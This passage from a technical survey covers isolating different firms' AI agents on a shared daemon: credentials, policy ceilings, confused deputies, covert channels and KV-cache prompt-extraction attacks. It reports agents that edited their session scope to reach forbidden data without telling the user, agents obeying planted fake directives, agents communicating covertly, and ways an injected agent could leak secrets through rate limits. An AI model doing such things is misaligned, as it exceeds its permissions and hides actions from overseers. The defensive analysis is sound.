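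How well this separates agents depends on which properties the operator picks. If Acme and Bolt both used the same harness, their program files and hashes would be identical. Even a unique hash identifies only the program, while an agent's instructions and principal usually come from configuration. To separate the two firms on one host, the operator would therefore need to give each firm its own user account or container and include that among the properties.

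### Tokens that name the agent and its principal

An account or an attested program identifies the caller, but a remote ordering service also needs to know whom the caller is acting for. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for limited access to online services, conveys this with tokens, which are credentials that a trusted service issues for a particular use. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) specifies how a program can use one token to obtain another. The new token can support impersonation, where it names only Acme and the service cannot tell the agent from the firm. It can also support delegation, where it names both Acme, whose authority applies, and the purchasing agent, which is the current actor. Acme should want delegation, because with impersonation its log could not show which of its agents accepted a price.

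*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design from the network company Cloudflare, proposes giving each agent a credential that identifies its current job as well as the agent and its principal. The credential expires no later than the job ends, often within minutes. Early expiry helps because an agent's credentials can end up in memory, logs or settings, and an expired one is of little use to whoever finds it. The token service that issues these credentials still has to identify the agent first, so tokens add to accounts and attestation but do not replace them.

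Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* addresses this by having the client keep a private key while the token service ties the token to the matching public key. With each request, the client sends a header signed with the private key, and the recipient checks the signature against the public key named in the token. If Bolt's agent copied Acme's token from a log, it could not produce the signature.

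According to Silverlock, the signature covers the web address and the type of request, but not the request's body or a tool's arguments. If all offers to Bolt go to one address, a proof made for an offer of €42 would also be valid for an offer of €48. Silverlock proposes that the harness finalize the complete request before the check and then send exactly that request.

A signature over the whole message would also give Acme and Bolt evidence of who sent it, which neither kernel credentials nor DPoP provides. When the daemon identifies Acme from a user ID, only the daemon sees that ID, so Bolt has to rely on the operator's log. If Acme's agent signs the offer itself, Bolt can check the signature. AGNTCY, an open-source project for communication between agents, takes this approach in its SHADI library. Its *Security Notes* separate permission to join the network from proof of which agent sent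 a message, because a member could otherwise present another agent's identity.

SHADI derives each agent's key from its human owner's secret key and the agent's name, so the owner can repeat the calculation to confirm that an agent is genuine. Outsiders cannot do this because they don't have the secret, and AGNTCY acknowledges that other parties on the network cannot yet get proof of which human owns an agent. Bolt could therefore verify that the same agent signed two offers, but it would need something else, such as a list of keys that Acme had confirmed, to verify that the agent was Acme's.

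### Where the private key must live

A key can't reliably identify an agent if the model can reveal it. A model can repeat anything in its context, and an attacker may plant instructions in a web page telling it to do so. The key must therefore stay out of the prompt, the conversation and every tool result. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds the key and signs the requests, so the model never receives the key.

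Keeping the key in the harness is safe only if the agent's tools can't read it there. An agent with a command shell under the same account as the harness could open a key file, list the environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts) or perhaps inspect the harness's memory. For such an agent, a separate signing process under another account would be a better place for the key. The harness would send that process a request and get back a signature, but never the key.

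AGNTCY applies a similar rule to secrets in general, delivering them directly to the program that will use them and not through the agent that starts it. On Linux and macOS, the agent may start an approved tool, which then contacts a delivery service. The service verifies the tool's identity and file path, and optionally its hash, then hands over the secret once and closes the channel. AGNTCY still permits passing secrets in environment variables, but counts this as disclosing the secret to the program that receives them.

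These measures keep an attacker from stealing the key, but not from misusing an agent that can get messages signed. If planted text persuades Acme's agent to offer €50, the harness will sign that offer like any other. The signature would prove to Bolt that the offer came through Acme's harness, and Acme would need other checks to block the offer.

### When one agent calls on behalf of another

Suppose Acme's purchasing agent starts a second agent to compare delivery costs, and the second agent calls the daemon. The daemon needs to identify both the caller (the delivery agent) and the principal it acts for (Acme). If the call identifies only Acme, the delivery agent may get the right to place orders. The daemon also can't determine whose login to use or whose budget to charge if the call identifies only the delivery agent.

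An OAuth token can record this as a chain, naming Acme as the principal and the delivery agent as the current actor, with the purchasing agent nested inside the delivery agent's entry as an earlier actor. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard treats earlier actors as information only and doesn't define how to preserve or validate the chain. A daemon that follows the standard should therefore not give the delivery agent more rights because the purchasing agent appears in the chain.

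McGuinness explains in *OAuth Actor Receipts* that, without separately signed evidence of each earlier step, the recipient also has to trust the service that issued the latest token to have preserved the names in the chain accurately. Inside Acme this may be acceptable, because Acme controls the service. When the chain crosses between Acme and Bolt, each firm would have to trust the other's token service about what happened at the other firm.

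Proposals to fix this are still drafts. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) found that existing specifications lacked a consistent way to represent agents that act for users across organisations. By June, Prasad and colleagues had defined six ways to carry a chain of actors, some of which show the recipient only part of the chain or only the current actor. Those would suit Acme if it wants to prove that a request is legitimate without telling Bolt how many agents it uses or what they do.

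Even a perfect chain works only if each task has one principal. Silverlock considers an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the agent answers Bob using a result it computed for Alice, it leaks her data even though every request carried a correct name. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to solve the whole problem, and the paper limits its design to tasks whose authority is fixed before they start. Acme and Bolt fit within that limit as long as each has its own agent. If they hired one neutral agent to negotiate for both, the daemon could identify the agent with certainty and still be unable to determine which firm's authority should apply to a given call.

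## Can one daemon keep the rules and credentials of different parties apart?

After the daemon identifies a call as coming from Bolt's agent, it must still select which rules to apply and which login to use. Acme and Bolt have each written rules, and the daemon holds logins for both. If it combines the rules incorrectly, one of Bolt's rules could allow access to Acme's records. If it picks the wrong login, Bolt's agent could place an order as Acme.

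### A ceiling that the data owner sets

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully developed way to combine rules from different authors, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). Millstone, Akidau and their colleagues work for Redpanda Data, a vendor with its own production version of the system, so they have an interest in its success.

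OBPE is a proxy that sits between agents and the services they use and holds the credentials for those services. Each service has a data policy owner, who writes an owner policy that sets the most any agent may do there. A separate agent policy can narrow this for a particular agent. The proxy denies every call by default, and only an owner rule can permit one. The service also refuses anything the login does not cover.

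Suppose Acme lets suppliers' agents look up the purchase requests in its ordering system. Acme owns the data, so it writes the owner policy. Bolt, a supplier, writes the agent policy for its sales agent.

| | Acme's owner policy | Bolt's agent policy | What the proxy applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Open ones | Those for valves | Open ones for valves |
| Most records per call | 200 | 100 | 100 |
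| Fields | Item, quantity, delivery date | Item, quantity, maximum price | Item, quantity |

The proxy applies both conditions, uses the lower cap and returns only the fields on both lists. If Acme allows query *q*, cap *n* and fields *F*, and Bolt's policy adds condition *t*, cap *m* and fields *G*, the result is *q* ∧ *t*, min(*n*, *m*) and *F* ∩ *G*. Bolt listed the maximum price, perhaps hoping to learn the €50 limit, but does not receive it because Acme's list omits it. Bolt also does not receive the delivery date because it forgot to list it.

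A policy can permit a call, deny it, or defer it, which means holding it until somebody outside the agent decides. When policies give different answers, the strictest one applies. Suppose Acme's owner policy forbids offers above €50 and the policy for its purchasing agent holds offers above €45 for approval. The proxy permits an offer of €42, holds one of €48 for a human buyer, and denies one of €51. The buyer can release the €48 offer as it stands, but the approval does not cover a different offer.

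The proxy also filters the service's response before passing it to the agent. It first removes records that the agent is not allowed to see, then fields, then sensitive passages in the remaining text.

### What the proof covers

Millstone and colleagues prove three properties of this scheme. The order in which the proxy reads the rules makes no difference. Once the owner has permitted a call, adding another restriction never gives the agent more access. No agent policy can allow anything that the owner policy alone would not allow.

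The proof relies on joining conditions with "and", taking the smaller of two caps, and intersecting two lists. These operations give the same result in any order, and none of them can expand what was already allowed. Mathematicians call such a combination a meet, the largest result that stays within every input.

The last of the three properties is the one Acme needs, because it holds for any well-formed policy that Bolt might write. Millstone and colleagues do exclude malicious policy authors from their threat model, so they don't claim to have defended the system against a Bolt that attacks it through the policy files. The proof also depends on five conditions:

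- The platform identifies the agent by something other than the contents of the call, and every request and every complete answer passes through the proxy.
- The proxy denies calls that no owner rule permits, and its rules, credentials and other inputs stay fixed while it decides.
- When the proxy joins two search filters, the service returns only records that satisfy both. If the service's query language can't guarantee this, the proxy must refuse the call.
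- The proxy drops a field from an update only if the service will then leave the stored value alone. It changes a number only in a direction known to be stricter.
- The proxy sends nothing to the service while a call is on hold, and any outside facts it relies on come from a source that the agent cannot alter.

If an agent has no policy of its own, only the owner's ceiling limits it. Acme should therefore use the ceiling to block Bolt's access to everything it needs to keep from Bolt. A narrower policy for Bolt's agent would not protect Acme if somebody registered a second Bolt agent and forgot to write a policy for it.

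The proof does not cover the search for sensitive passages in free text. If an Acme buyer typed "we could stretch to fifty" into a notes field, a pattern for "€50" would miss it. Removing the whole field is safe, at least for that one answer.

To remove a field from a tool's answer, the proxy needs a description of the answer's fields, and most tools come without one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared their output format. For the rest, the operator would have to write and maintain the description.

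### A test on mock services

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of OBPE on mock copies of Jira, which tracks tasks, and ServiceNow, which handles IT and support requests. They ran each of 71 tasks three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for 3,621 trials in total. The main comparison tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI with and without the proxy. All four had the same six written rules about handling data.

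A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect in the service. The failure rate was 57.6% with the written rules alone and 0.2% with the proxy added. Some groups of similar tasks were much larger than others. Weighting each group equally gave an estimated reduction of 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), which is smaller than the raw difference.

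The written rules mostly changed what agents said in their final answers. They cut exact disclosures there from 27.5% to 3.7% of trials, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. This matters to Acme because a negotiating agent that has seen a secret price can act on it without stating it.

Controlling access to whole records was not enough either. In a separate series of trials with one model, rules about which records an agent could open or change prevented failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, hiding field values and guarding updates raised it to 88.6%, and searching the remaining text for sensitive patterns raised it to 100%. So if Acme lets Bolt open a purchase request, Acme also has to decide what Bolt can see in it.

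With the proxy, the unweighted share of trials in which the agent did what the user asked fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was deliberate, since 12 of the 71 tasks involved a request that the policy denied or put on hold, and agents behind the proxy completed none of these. They completed 71.7% of trials on the 54 tasks in which the proxy altered the exchange, and 90.0% on the five in which it left the exchange unchanged. Five tasks are too few to show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work. The share of trials in which the agent completed the task safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, according to the language model that judged the answers.

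In the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, four final answers contained a protected email address that the proxy had correctly withheld from the agent. The agents had worked out each address from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, the proxy correctly hid a field, but the agent learned about it from the number of records that matched its searches.

The test also exposed a fault outside the proxy. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock service misapplied the combined filter the proxy sent, and in 65 of these it searched more broadly than it should have. This broke the condition about joining filters. Leaving out all 116 trials changes the estimated reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. But if Acme and Crane were customers of the same ordering system, a real service with this fault could return Crane's records to an agent that should see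 only Acme's.

The evaluation with mock services included no cross-tenant tests. Its results are good evidence that a proxy can hold agents to one owner's limits, but they don't show whether it can enforce two firms' limits on each other.

### Passing authority to another agent

Limits on an agent achieve little if it can get around them by asking another agent for help. In EdgeCitadel, the runtime underneath Airlock, an agent that wants to delegate a task has to ask its local daemon to start it. Zhan and colleagues give the rule that the daemon applies:

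Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child's agent) ∩ Scope(parent)

An agent's grant is what the administrator allows it to do in general, and its scope is what it may do for the current task. A child task gets at most the permissions in both its own agent's grant and its parent's scope. Each permission specifies a kind of action and a specific target, such as a command to one device.

Suppose Acme's purchasing agent is allowed to read delivery prices and send offers to Bolt. It delegates a task to a delivery agent whose grant covers reading delivery prices and booking lorries. For this task, the delivery agent can only read delivery prices. It can't send offers because its own grant doesn't cover them, and it can't book lorries because the purchasing agent isn't allowed to. If the delivery agent could use its full grant, text planted on a supplier's page could cause the purchasing agent to have it book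 a lorry.

EdgeCitadel, described in the short paper *Poster* (2026), adds limits on delegation itself. A chain of delegations can have at most five steps, and a request expires after 90 seconds. The system also compares the first 200 characters of each request with earlier ones to catch two agents that keep passing the same task back and forth. An agent could presumably defeat the comparison by changing a word, but the five-step limit would still end the chain.

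Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) handles this by adding forbidden combinations to the scope. When one agent delegates to another, the system keeps only the permissions they share but keeps every forbidden combination from both, so delegation cannot remove a prohibition. Acme could let its agents read the maximum price and write to suppliers but forbid them from doing both in one session.

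Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's tool call directly into the agent's sequence of actions, so that the result would not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. In four sets of tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of data thefts that succeeded fell from 75–100% to zero. The share of useful work the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Muruaga acknowledges that the guarantee covers only the combinations that someone has listed.

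It isn't always obvious which of two permissions is narrower. Permission to read one file is narrower than permission to read the whole folder. But if one agent may offer up to €50 each for 100 valves and another may offer up to €45 each for 1,000, neither permission contains the other. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for delegation among agents, acknowledges that how to order permissions remains specific to each domain. The daemon could take the lower value of each term and allow offers of up to €45 each for 100 valves, but someone who knows the business has to choose price and quantity as the terms to compare.

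### When two firms claim the same record

All these schemes rely on an authority that nobody in the system disputes. OBPE has a data policy owner for each service, and EdgeCitadel has an administrator who writes the grants. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines the rules of a company's platform, teams, users and agents so that an agent is at least as restricted as the one that called it, but all those levels belong to one enterprise. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proves that its monitor enforces the policy it receives, and assumes that this policy faithfully represents what the user wants.

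A single owner makes sense for Acme's maximum price, but less sense for the order that the firms create when they agree on €42 a valve. Bolt wants to show the order to a subcontractor that will make some of the parts, while Acme wants to keep the price confidential. Each firm can reasonably claim the right to set the order's ceiling.

Letting both firms write owner rules would not solve this. OBPE uses a policy language called Cedar, which allows a call if at least one permission matches it and no rule forbids it. Bolt could then give its subcontractor access to the order by adding a permission, unless Acme had already forbidden this. This does not contradict the proof, which covers added restrictions and explicitly excludes new permissions at the same level.

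The daemon could instead keep the firms' rules separate and require permission under both. That would keep the price from the subcontractor, but it would also give each firm a veto. If Bolt later regretted selling at €42, it could withdraw its permission and stop Acme's agent from reading Acme's own order. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor similarly lets any rule that denies an action override every rule that allows it.

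Narrowing works when the only question is whom to keep out. It fails when one party has a right to get in, because the strictest rule then favours whoever wants to block access. The firms need some other way to decide:

- They can divide the record, so that each firm sets the ceiling for the fields it supplied. This works for Acme's delivery notes but not for the price, which belongs to both.
- They can each keep a copy of the finished order under their own rules. Neither can then lock the other out, but neither can technically control what the other does with its copy, so Acme would have to rely on a confidentiality clause in the contract.
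- They can fix the permissions before trading starts and let the daemon change them only when both firms approve. They would still need an arbiter for cases that the rules did not foresee.

Separate copies are probably the best choice for finished orders, since firms already keep their own copies of contracts. Fixed permissions work better during the negotiation, because both agents have to work from the same current offer.

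Whichever they choose, the daemon has to record who may change each ceiling and refuse changes from anyone else. This is still necessary when the data policy owner is trusted, as in OBPE. OBPE states that the proxy enforces the ceiling as written and that a human remains responsible for choosing the right one, which assumes that everybody knows who that human is.

### A program that uses the wrong authority

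Good rules don't help if the daemon carries out one party's request with another party's login. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example of this mistake, which involved a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had installed the compiler in a system directory and given it permission to write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

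The compiler was acting for two parties. It wrote the statistics on Tymshare's authority and should have written the debugging output on the user's. But a file name identifies only the file, not whose authority to use when accessing it, so the operating system applied all the compiler's rights.

A shared daemon that holds logins for both Acme and Bolt is in the same position. Suppose each request includes a field for the account to use. Bolt's agent can put "Acme" in that field, and a daemon that doesn't check whether the agent may use that account will place the order with Acme's login. Checking that the account exists or that the login is valid would not catch this.

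The incident convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* show how this would work for the compiler on a Unix system. The program that starts the compiler opens the debugging file itself, with its own limited rights, and passes the open file to the compiler. If a user asked for the billing file, the attempt to open it would fail before the compiler received anything. The compiler no longer has to work out whose authority applies, because the file was opened with the calling program's rights.

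Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from access control systems, so capabilities are more than a different way to write down the same permissions.

When the operator sets up a connection for Bolt's agent, the daemon can link that connection to Bolt's login and no other. Requests have no field for an account, so Bolt's agent cannot ask for Acme's.

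### Why a correct check can still fail

Linking one login to one caller works as long as each agent serves only one firm. But suppose Acme buys its valves through an agency that also buys for Crane, Acme's competitor. The agency's agent has a single credential for the ordering system that covers both customers.

Such systems usually let the caller name the customer in the request. If the agent asks for Crane's records, the service confirms that the agency is allowed to see them and returns them. This is safe when an ordinary program fills in the name, because its code determines which customer it requests. A language model, however, fills in the name based on everything in its context. If Bolt's product page suggests comparing Crane's recent prices, the agent may request Crane's records while working for Acme, and it might then mention them to Bolt.

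Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, give this problem its name. A stochastic deputy has authority over more than the current task needs, chooses what to use through a process that nobody can prove correct, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. If *E* is the set of customers that the credential covers, a single successful manipulation can expose

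⋃ Rows(*t*), for all *t* in *E*,

that is, the records of every customer in the set. Nobody has stolen a credential or bypassed a check.

Capabilities alone don't solve this. The agency's agent could hold one genuine capability for Acme's records and another for Crane's, and planted text could still lead it to use the wrong one. According to Baig and colleagues, the classical remedies depend on a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data, which a language model can't do.

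### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues propose removing the tool's customer parameter so that the agent can't choose whose records to query. The service instead takes the permitted scope from a credential with a verified signature and applies it to every database query, in a layer below any code that the agent can influence. Even a manipulated model then has no way to request Crane's records.

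They tested this on a hotel management system. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that operates it. In each trial, an agent was working for one hotel with a credential that covered three, and the researchers counted a leak if a tool returned another hotel's data. They ran 373 trials with eight configurations of models from five providers, and compared three versions of the service:

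- The agent names the hotel, and the service checks that the credential covers it.
- The agent cannot name a hotel, and the service takes the current hotel from the session.
- The agent names the hotel as in the first version, but its instructions forbid it to retrieve data about any other hotel.

Some trials contained obvious attacks, such as a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's notes. In the most revealing request, the user simply said they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures from a second hotel. When the agents could name the hotel, 26 of 41 requested the other hotel's data, and the service supplied it every time. The 15 that did not request it were all versions of GPT-5.6.

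The check worked correctly in all 26 cases, since the credential did cover the second hotel. But neither the check nor a detector of malicious text could have determined whether the user should have had the comparison. Some agents noted that the request might not be authorised but included the figures anyway.

The instruction helped. In 33 trials with the same request, no agent retrieved the other hotel's data. Eighteen of those trials used Claude models, which had leaked the data every time without the instruction. But the researchers tested this version only with Claude and GPT-5.6, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 10% given so few trials. Good behaviour in one model also may not carry over to the next. When agents could name the hotel, an earlier GPT model obeyed the fake system directive in all 18 trials, while the GPT-5.6 versions obeyed it in none of 15.

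Without the parameter, the service never accepted a request for another hotel in the 56 trials that used the comparison request. In 12 of those trials, the agent still obtained another hotel's data, because the test setup stored the session's scope where agents with general access to the computer could change it. These 12 agents (11 Gemini and one GPT) changed the scope and then used the tool normally, and none of them told the user.

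Further trials showed that access alone does not explain these escapes. Baig and colleagues ran a Claude model 15 times with general access to the computer and 15 times without it, and the model never changed the scope. An operator can't count on that, because the next model might behave differently, but the operator can control whether the agent can reach the scope.

In the deployed system, the scope is part of a signed token, and changing the scope without the signing key invalidates the signature. The server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credentials that the researchers sent it. They did not test whether it accepts a valid credential.

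In the experiment, the service limited each session to the hotel that the agent was working on. The deployed design is less strict and lets an agent access any hotel that its credential covers, as the authors say. If the buying agency used that design with its existing credential, one manipulated agent could still obtain both Acme's and Crane's records. To prevent this, the agency would need a separate credential for each customer and would have to give the agent only the one for its current task.

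### What it takes within one process

One daemon can keep Acme's and Bolt's access separate if it chooses both the rules and the login based on a caller identity that the agents cannot alter, and if each login covers only one firm. If a login covered both firms, any mistake in the rules could leak data between them. With separate logins, the ordering system would reject a request from Bolt's agent for Acme's records even if a rule in the daemon allowed it.

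The agents must also have no other way to reach the protected services or the daemon's settings. The 12 escapes happened even though the tool itself had no flaw. A daemon has the same weakness if Bolt's agent can write to the file that holds its table of callers and logins, however carefully the developers designed the daemon's requests.

Each call has to start with nothing left over from the last one. Daemons often keep database connections open and reuse them to save time. If the daemon sets a connection's scope to Acme and then uses that connection for Bolt without resetting it, Bolt's agent receives Acme's records. Baig and colleagues point out that no query would be wrong and the leak would not show up in the log. They avoided the problem by opening a new connection for every request, which took 638 milliseconds over their private network, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They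 now think reusing connections and resetting the scope each time would be better, but they haven't built this because a faulty reset would cause the leak they wanted to prevent.

The limits have to cover all the data a query uses. In the hotel system, a booking at one hotel can refer to a guest record that another hotel created. For one pair of tables, 15.72% of the references crossed between hotels, so filtering only the bookings would have left guests' names and telephone numbers exposed. If Acme's and Bolt's orders refer to a shared list of contacts, the daemon must filter that list too.

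Baig and colleagues describe two places to put the filter, which differ in what happens when code skips it. If the database applies the filter, any attempt to bypass it produces an error. If a module in the application applies it, any code that connects to the database without using that module can read every customer's data. The deployed hotel system uses the application module, the weaker option, because Baig and colleagues had not yet been cleared to make the changes to the production database that the stronger one requires. Static analysis of the server's code found no tool that skipped the module.

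A shared daemon faces a similar risk because it holds both firms' logins in its memory, and the operating system does not separate the part that serves Bolt from the part that serves Acme. A programming error that let Bolt's agent read the daemon's memory could expose Acme's login, and neither firm's rules would prevent this. Acme can limit the damage by giving the daemon a login that expires quickly and covers only the purchases Acme is negotiating.

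## Can one agent learn about or disturb another through the daemon?

Suppose the operator has followed all the advice so far, so the daemon identifies Acme's and Bolt's agents by separate accounts, applies each firm's own rules and uses each firm's own login. Both agents still send their calls to one process, where the calls wait in the same queue and may count towards the same limits. If the daemon answered Bolt in half a second yesterday and takes three seconds today, Bolt can guess that Acme is busy, even though every permission check worked.

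Some of the designs described earlier do not cover this problem. AID-Guard excludes side channels and denial of service, and Millstone and colleagues exclude timing and cache side channels from the attacks that their proxy, OBPE, has to stop.

### What noninterference requires

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the standard that rules out such effects. SRI, a research institute where researchers developed the theory further, explains that one party does not interfere with another if none of the first party's actions can influence what the second sees afterwards.

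For the daemon, let *w* be any sequence of actions by the two agents, and let *w*∖*A* be the same sequence with all of Acme's actions removed. Let out(*B*, *w*) be everything that Bolt observes after *w*. Acme does not interfere with Bolt if

out(*B*, *w*) = out(*B*, *w*∖*A*), for every *w*.

Suppose Acme's agent reads its price limit and asks three suppliers for quotes, and then Bolt's agent looks up a delivery rate. Noninterference requires that Bolt get the same answer if we delete Acme's four actions. Unlike a permission, which concerns one action by one agent, it compares two whole histories, here with and without Acme's actions. It must hold for every sequence of actions, so one exception breaks it, and no number of successful tests can prove it.

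Swapping the firms in the formula gives a second guarantee. If nothing Bolt does affects what Acme's agent observes, Bolt can't delay or block Acme's calls. But Acme's offers have to reach Bolt, so the firms would want noninterference for everything except the messages they have agreed to exchange.

A noninterference proof depends on what counts as an observation. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, distinguishes a model, which describes what the system does, from a policy, which sets the security requirements. The proof shows that the model satisfies the policy. If the model includes the daemon's answers but not how long they take, the daemon could be proved to satisfy the policy and still reveal through its delays how busy Acme is.

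### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described a related problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could encode information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it loads the machine while its owner watches the load from another program.

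Lampson's program leaks information on purpose, through what is called a covert channel. In a side channel, the victim's ordinary activity reveals information without the victim's cooperation. Acme has to worry about both, because text planted on a web page could make its own agent leak information deliberately. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident also communicated deliberately, through a service they shared.

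### A common limit of 100 calls a minute

Suppose the daemon accepts 100 calls a minute in total, and only Acme's and Bolt's agents use it. Bolt has made 60 calls this minute. If the daemon refuses Bolt's next call, Bolt learns that Acme has used the other 40, and if the daemon accepts it, that Acme has used fewer. Bolt can test for a different number by making more or fewer calls first.

Each yes-or-no observation gives Bolt at most one bit of information, and less if Bolt could already guess the answer. If Acme reaches 40 calls in only one minute out of ten, each observation gives an average of −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Bolt can learn more by calling repeatedly at the end of the minute until the daemon refuses, which reveals how many calls Acme made. That number has 101 possible values, so Bolt learns at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

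Knowing how many calls Acme's agent makes can help Bolt negotiate, even if Bolt sees no prices. If Bolt asks for €48 and Acme's agent immediately makes 30 more calls than usual, Acme may be asking other suppliers for quotes.

An agent under an attacker's control could even send the price. In binary, 50 is 110010. Acme's agent could use up one minute's limit to send a 1 and stay quiet for a minute to send a 0, so Bolt would have the €50 price limit after six minutes.

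Bolt can also make 100 calls in the first second of every minute, which leaves none for Acme. Fixed shares of 50 calls each prevent both problems, because whether the daemon refuses Bolt then depends only on Bolt's own calls. The cost is idle capacity:

| | Common limit of 100 | Fixed shares of 50 | 30 each, plus a common pool of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme wants 80 calls and Bolt wants 10 | 80 and 10 | 50 and 10 | 70 and 10 |
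| Acme wants 80 calls, but Bolt first makes as many as it can | 0 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| Can Bolt learn about Acme's activity from refusals? | Yes | No | Yes, through the pool |

In the first case, fixed shares leave 40 calls unused while Acme goes without 30 that it wanted. The waste can get worse as more firms join, since ten firms would get only ten calls each. Lending out unused calls recovers some capacity, but then the number Bolt can borrow depends on how many Acme has used. The common pool in the last column guarantees Acme some service but does not hide its activity.

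A shared limit in Linux once let outsiders learn about other people's connections. Linux sent at most 100 network replies of one kind per second across all connections (Cao 2016). An attacker could send a forged packet that would trigger such a reply only if it matched somebody else's connection. The attacker then used up the limit on its own connection and counted the replies. If only 99 arrived, the forged packet had matched. *Off-Path TCP Exploits*, by Cao, Qian and colleagues, showed that this let an attacker find out whether any two computers on the internet were communicating, and then infer the numbers that keep their data in order.

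The first fix, by the Linux developer Eric Dumazet, raised the limit to 1,000 and varied it at random, so an attacker would need many more attempts. Linux later switched off the shared limit by default because the kernel also limits each connection separately. Random variation would also slow Bolt down, but separate limits remove this channel.

### Waiting in the same queue

Queues leak information in much the same way. The language model in *Governed MCP* takes 358 milliseconds to judge a call and handles one at a time. If Bolt's agent has nothing else waiting and gets its verdict after 1.79 seconds, it can infer that about four calls from other agents were ahead of it. Bolt can also fill the queue to delay Acme's acceptance of an offer past the deadline.

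The daemon could take one call from each firm in turn. An Acme call would then wait for little more than one Bolt call, however many Bolt sends. But Bolt could still measure whether it had to wait for Acme. To hide Acme's activity, the daemon would have to reserve every second turn for Acme even when Acme has nothing to send, which would halve the capacity available to Bolt at those times. Running a separate model for each firm would avoid the waiting but needs more hardware.

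### Remembered answers

A daemon may keep a cache of recent answers so that it doesn't have to fetch the same thing twice. Suppose Bolt's agent requests a rival supplier's catalogue and gets it in 5 milliseconds, when a fresh copy normally takes 300. Bolt can tell that someone using the daemon requested the catalogue recently, and if Acme is the only other customer, Bolt knows it was Acme.

Some caches also match requests with similar meaning but different wording. *Cache Sharing in LLM serving system*, a project page on attacks on shared caches, explains that a stored answer comes back immediately, so a sharp drop in waiting time shows that somebody has asked a similar question. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) uses timing to detect reuse both in these caches and in the ones inside model servers.

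Bolt can also disturb Acme by filling the cache with its own requests, which pushes out Acme's entries and slows Acme's next lookups. Giving each firm a separate, fixed-size cache prevents this, but the daemon then has to fetch and store some answers twice.

### How a shared model server can reveal prompts

The caches inside model servers can reveal much more than whether somebody asked a question. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes intermediate results for each one. The server stores these results in a key-value (KV) cache. Because the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, the server can reuse them when another prompt starts with the same words.

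*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that one customer of a shared server could use this cache to reconstruct another's prompts. The attack was on SGLang, a program for running language models. By default, SGLang first serves the waiting requests that share the longest opening with something in the cache. Suppose Acme's prompt contains "Pay at most €50 a valve" and Bolt knows everything up to the euro sign. Bolt sends several requests, each with a different guess at the next token, and surrounds them with filler requests that make the order of the answers easier to read. The server answers the correct guess before the wrong ones. Bolt adds that token to what it knows and guesses the next.

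The researchers ran the model Llama2-13B on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and used another copy of the model to suggest likely next tokens. In the main test, they attacked 1,333 prompts from three collections. When they knew nothing about a prompt, they recovered 1,075 in full (81%) and 236 in part. When they knew the template and needed only the details the user had filled in, they recovered those details in full for 1,318 prompts (99%). The paper's headline success rates of 95% without prior knowledge and 99% with the template also count partial recoveries.

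Knowing the template also reduced the number of guesses the attack needed. Recovering a user's sex, age, weight and height from a health prompt took 60 requests. Recovering the first part of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. This matters to Acme because a purchasing agent's instructions may follow a standard template in which the maximum price is one of the few unknown parts.

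The main test favoured the attacker, since only one simulated user was sending prompts, and the counts of guesses leave out the filler requests. In another test, the researchers could still extract nearly whole prompts with fewer than 200 simulated users, together sending less than one request a second. With more users, new requests pushed the target prompt out of memory before the attack finished. The researchers did not attack a public cloud service, where Bolt's request might reach a different processor from Acme's.

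Wu and colleagues identify three conditions for the attack: the cache keeps entries for as long as memory allows, customers can observe at least one bit about whether the server reused an entry, and customers have wide control over what requests they send and how many. They suggest, but did not test, weakening the second condition by moving a request forward only if it matches several more tokens than competing requests. Bolt would then have to guess several tokens at once.

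### Leaks through a shared provider account

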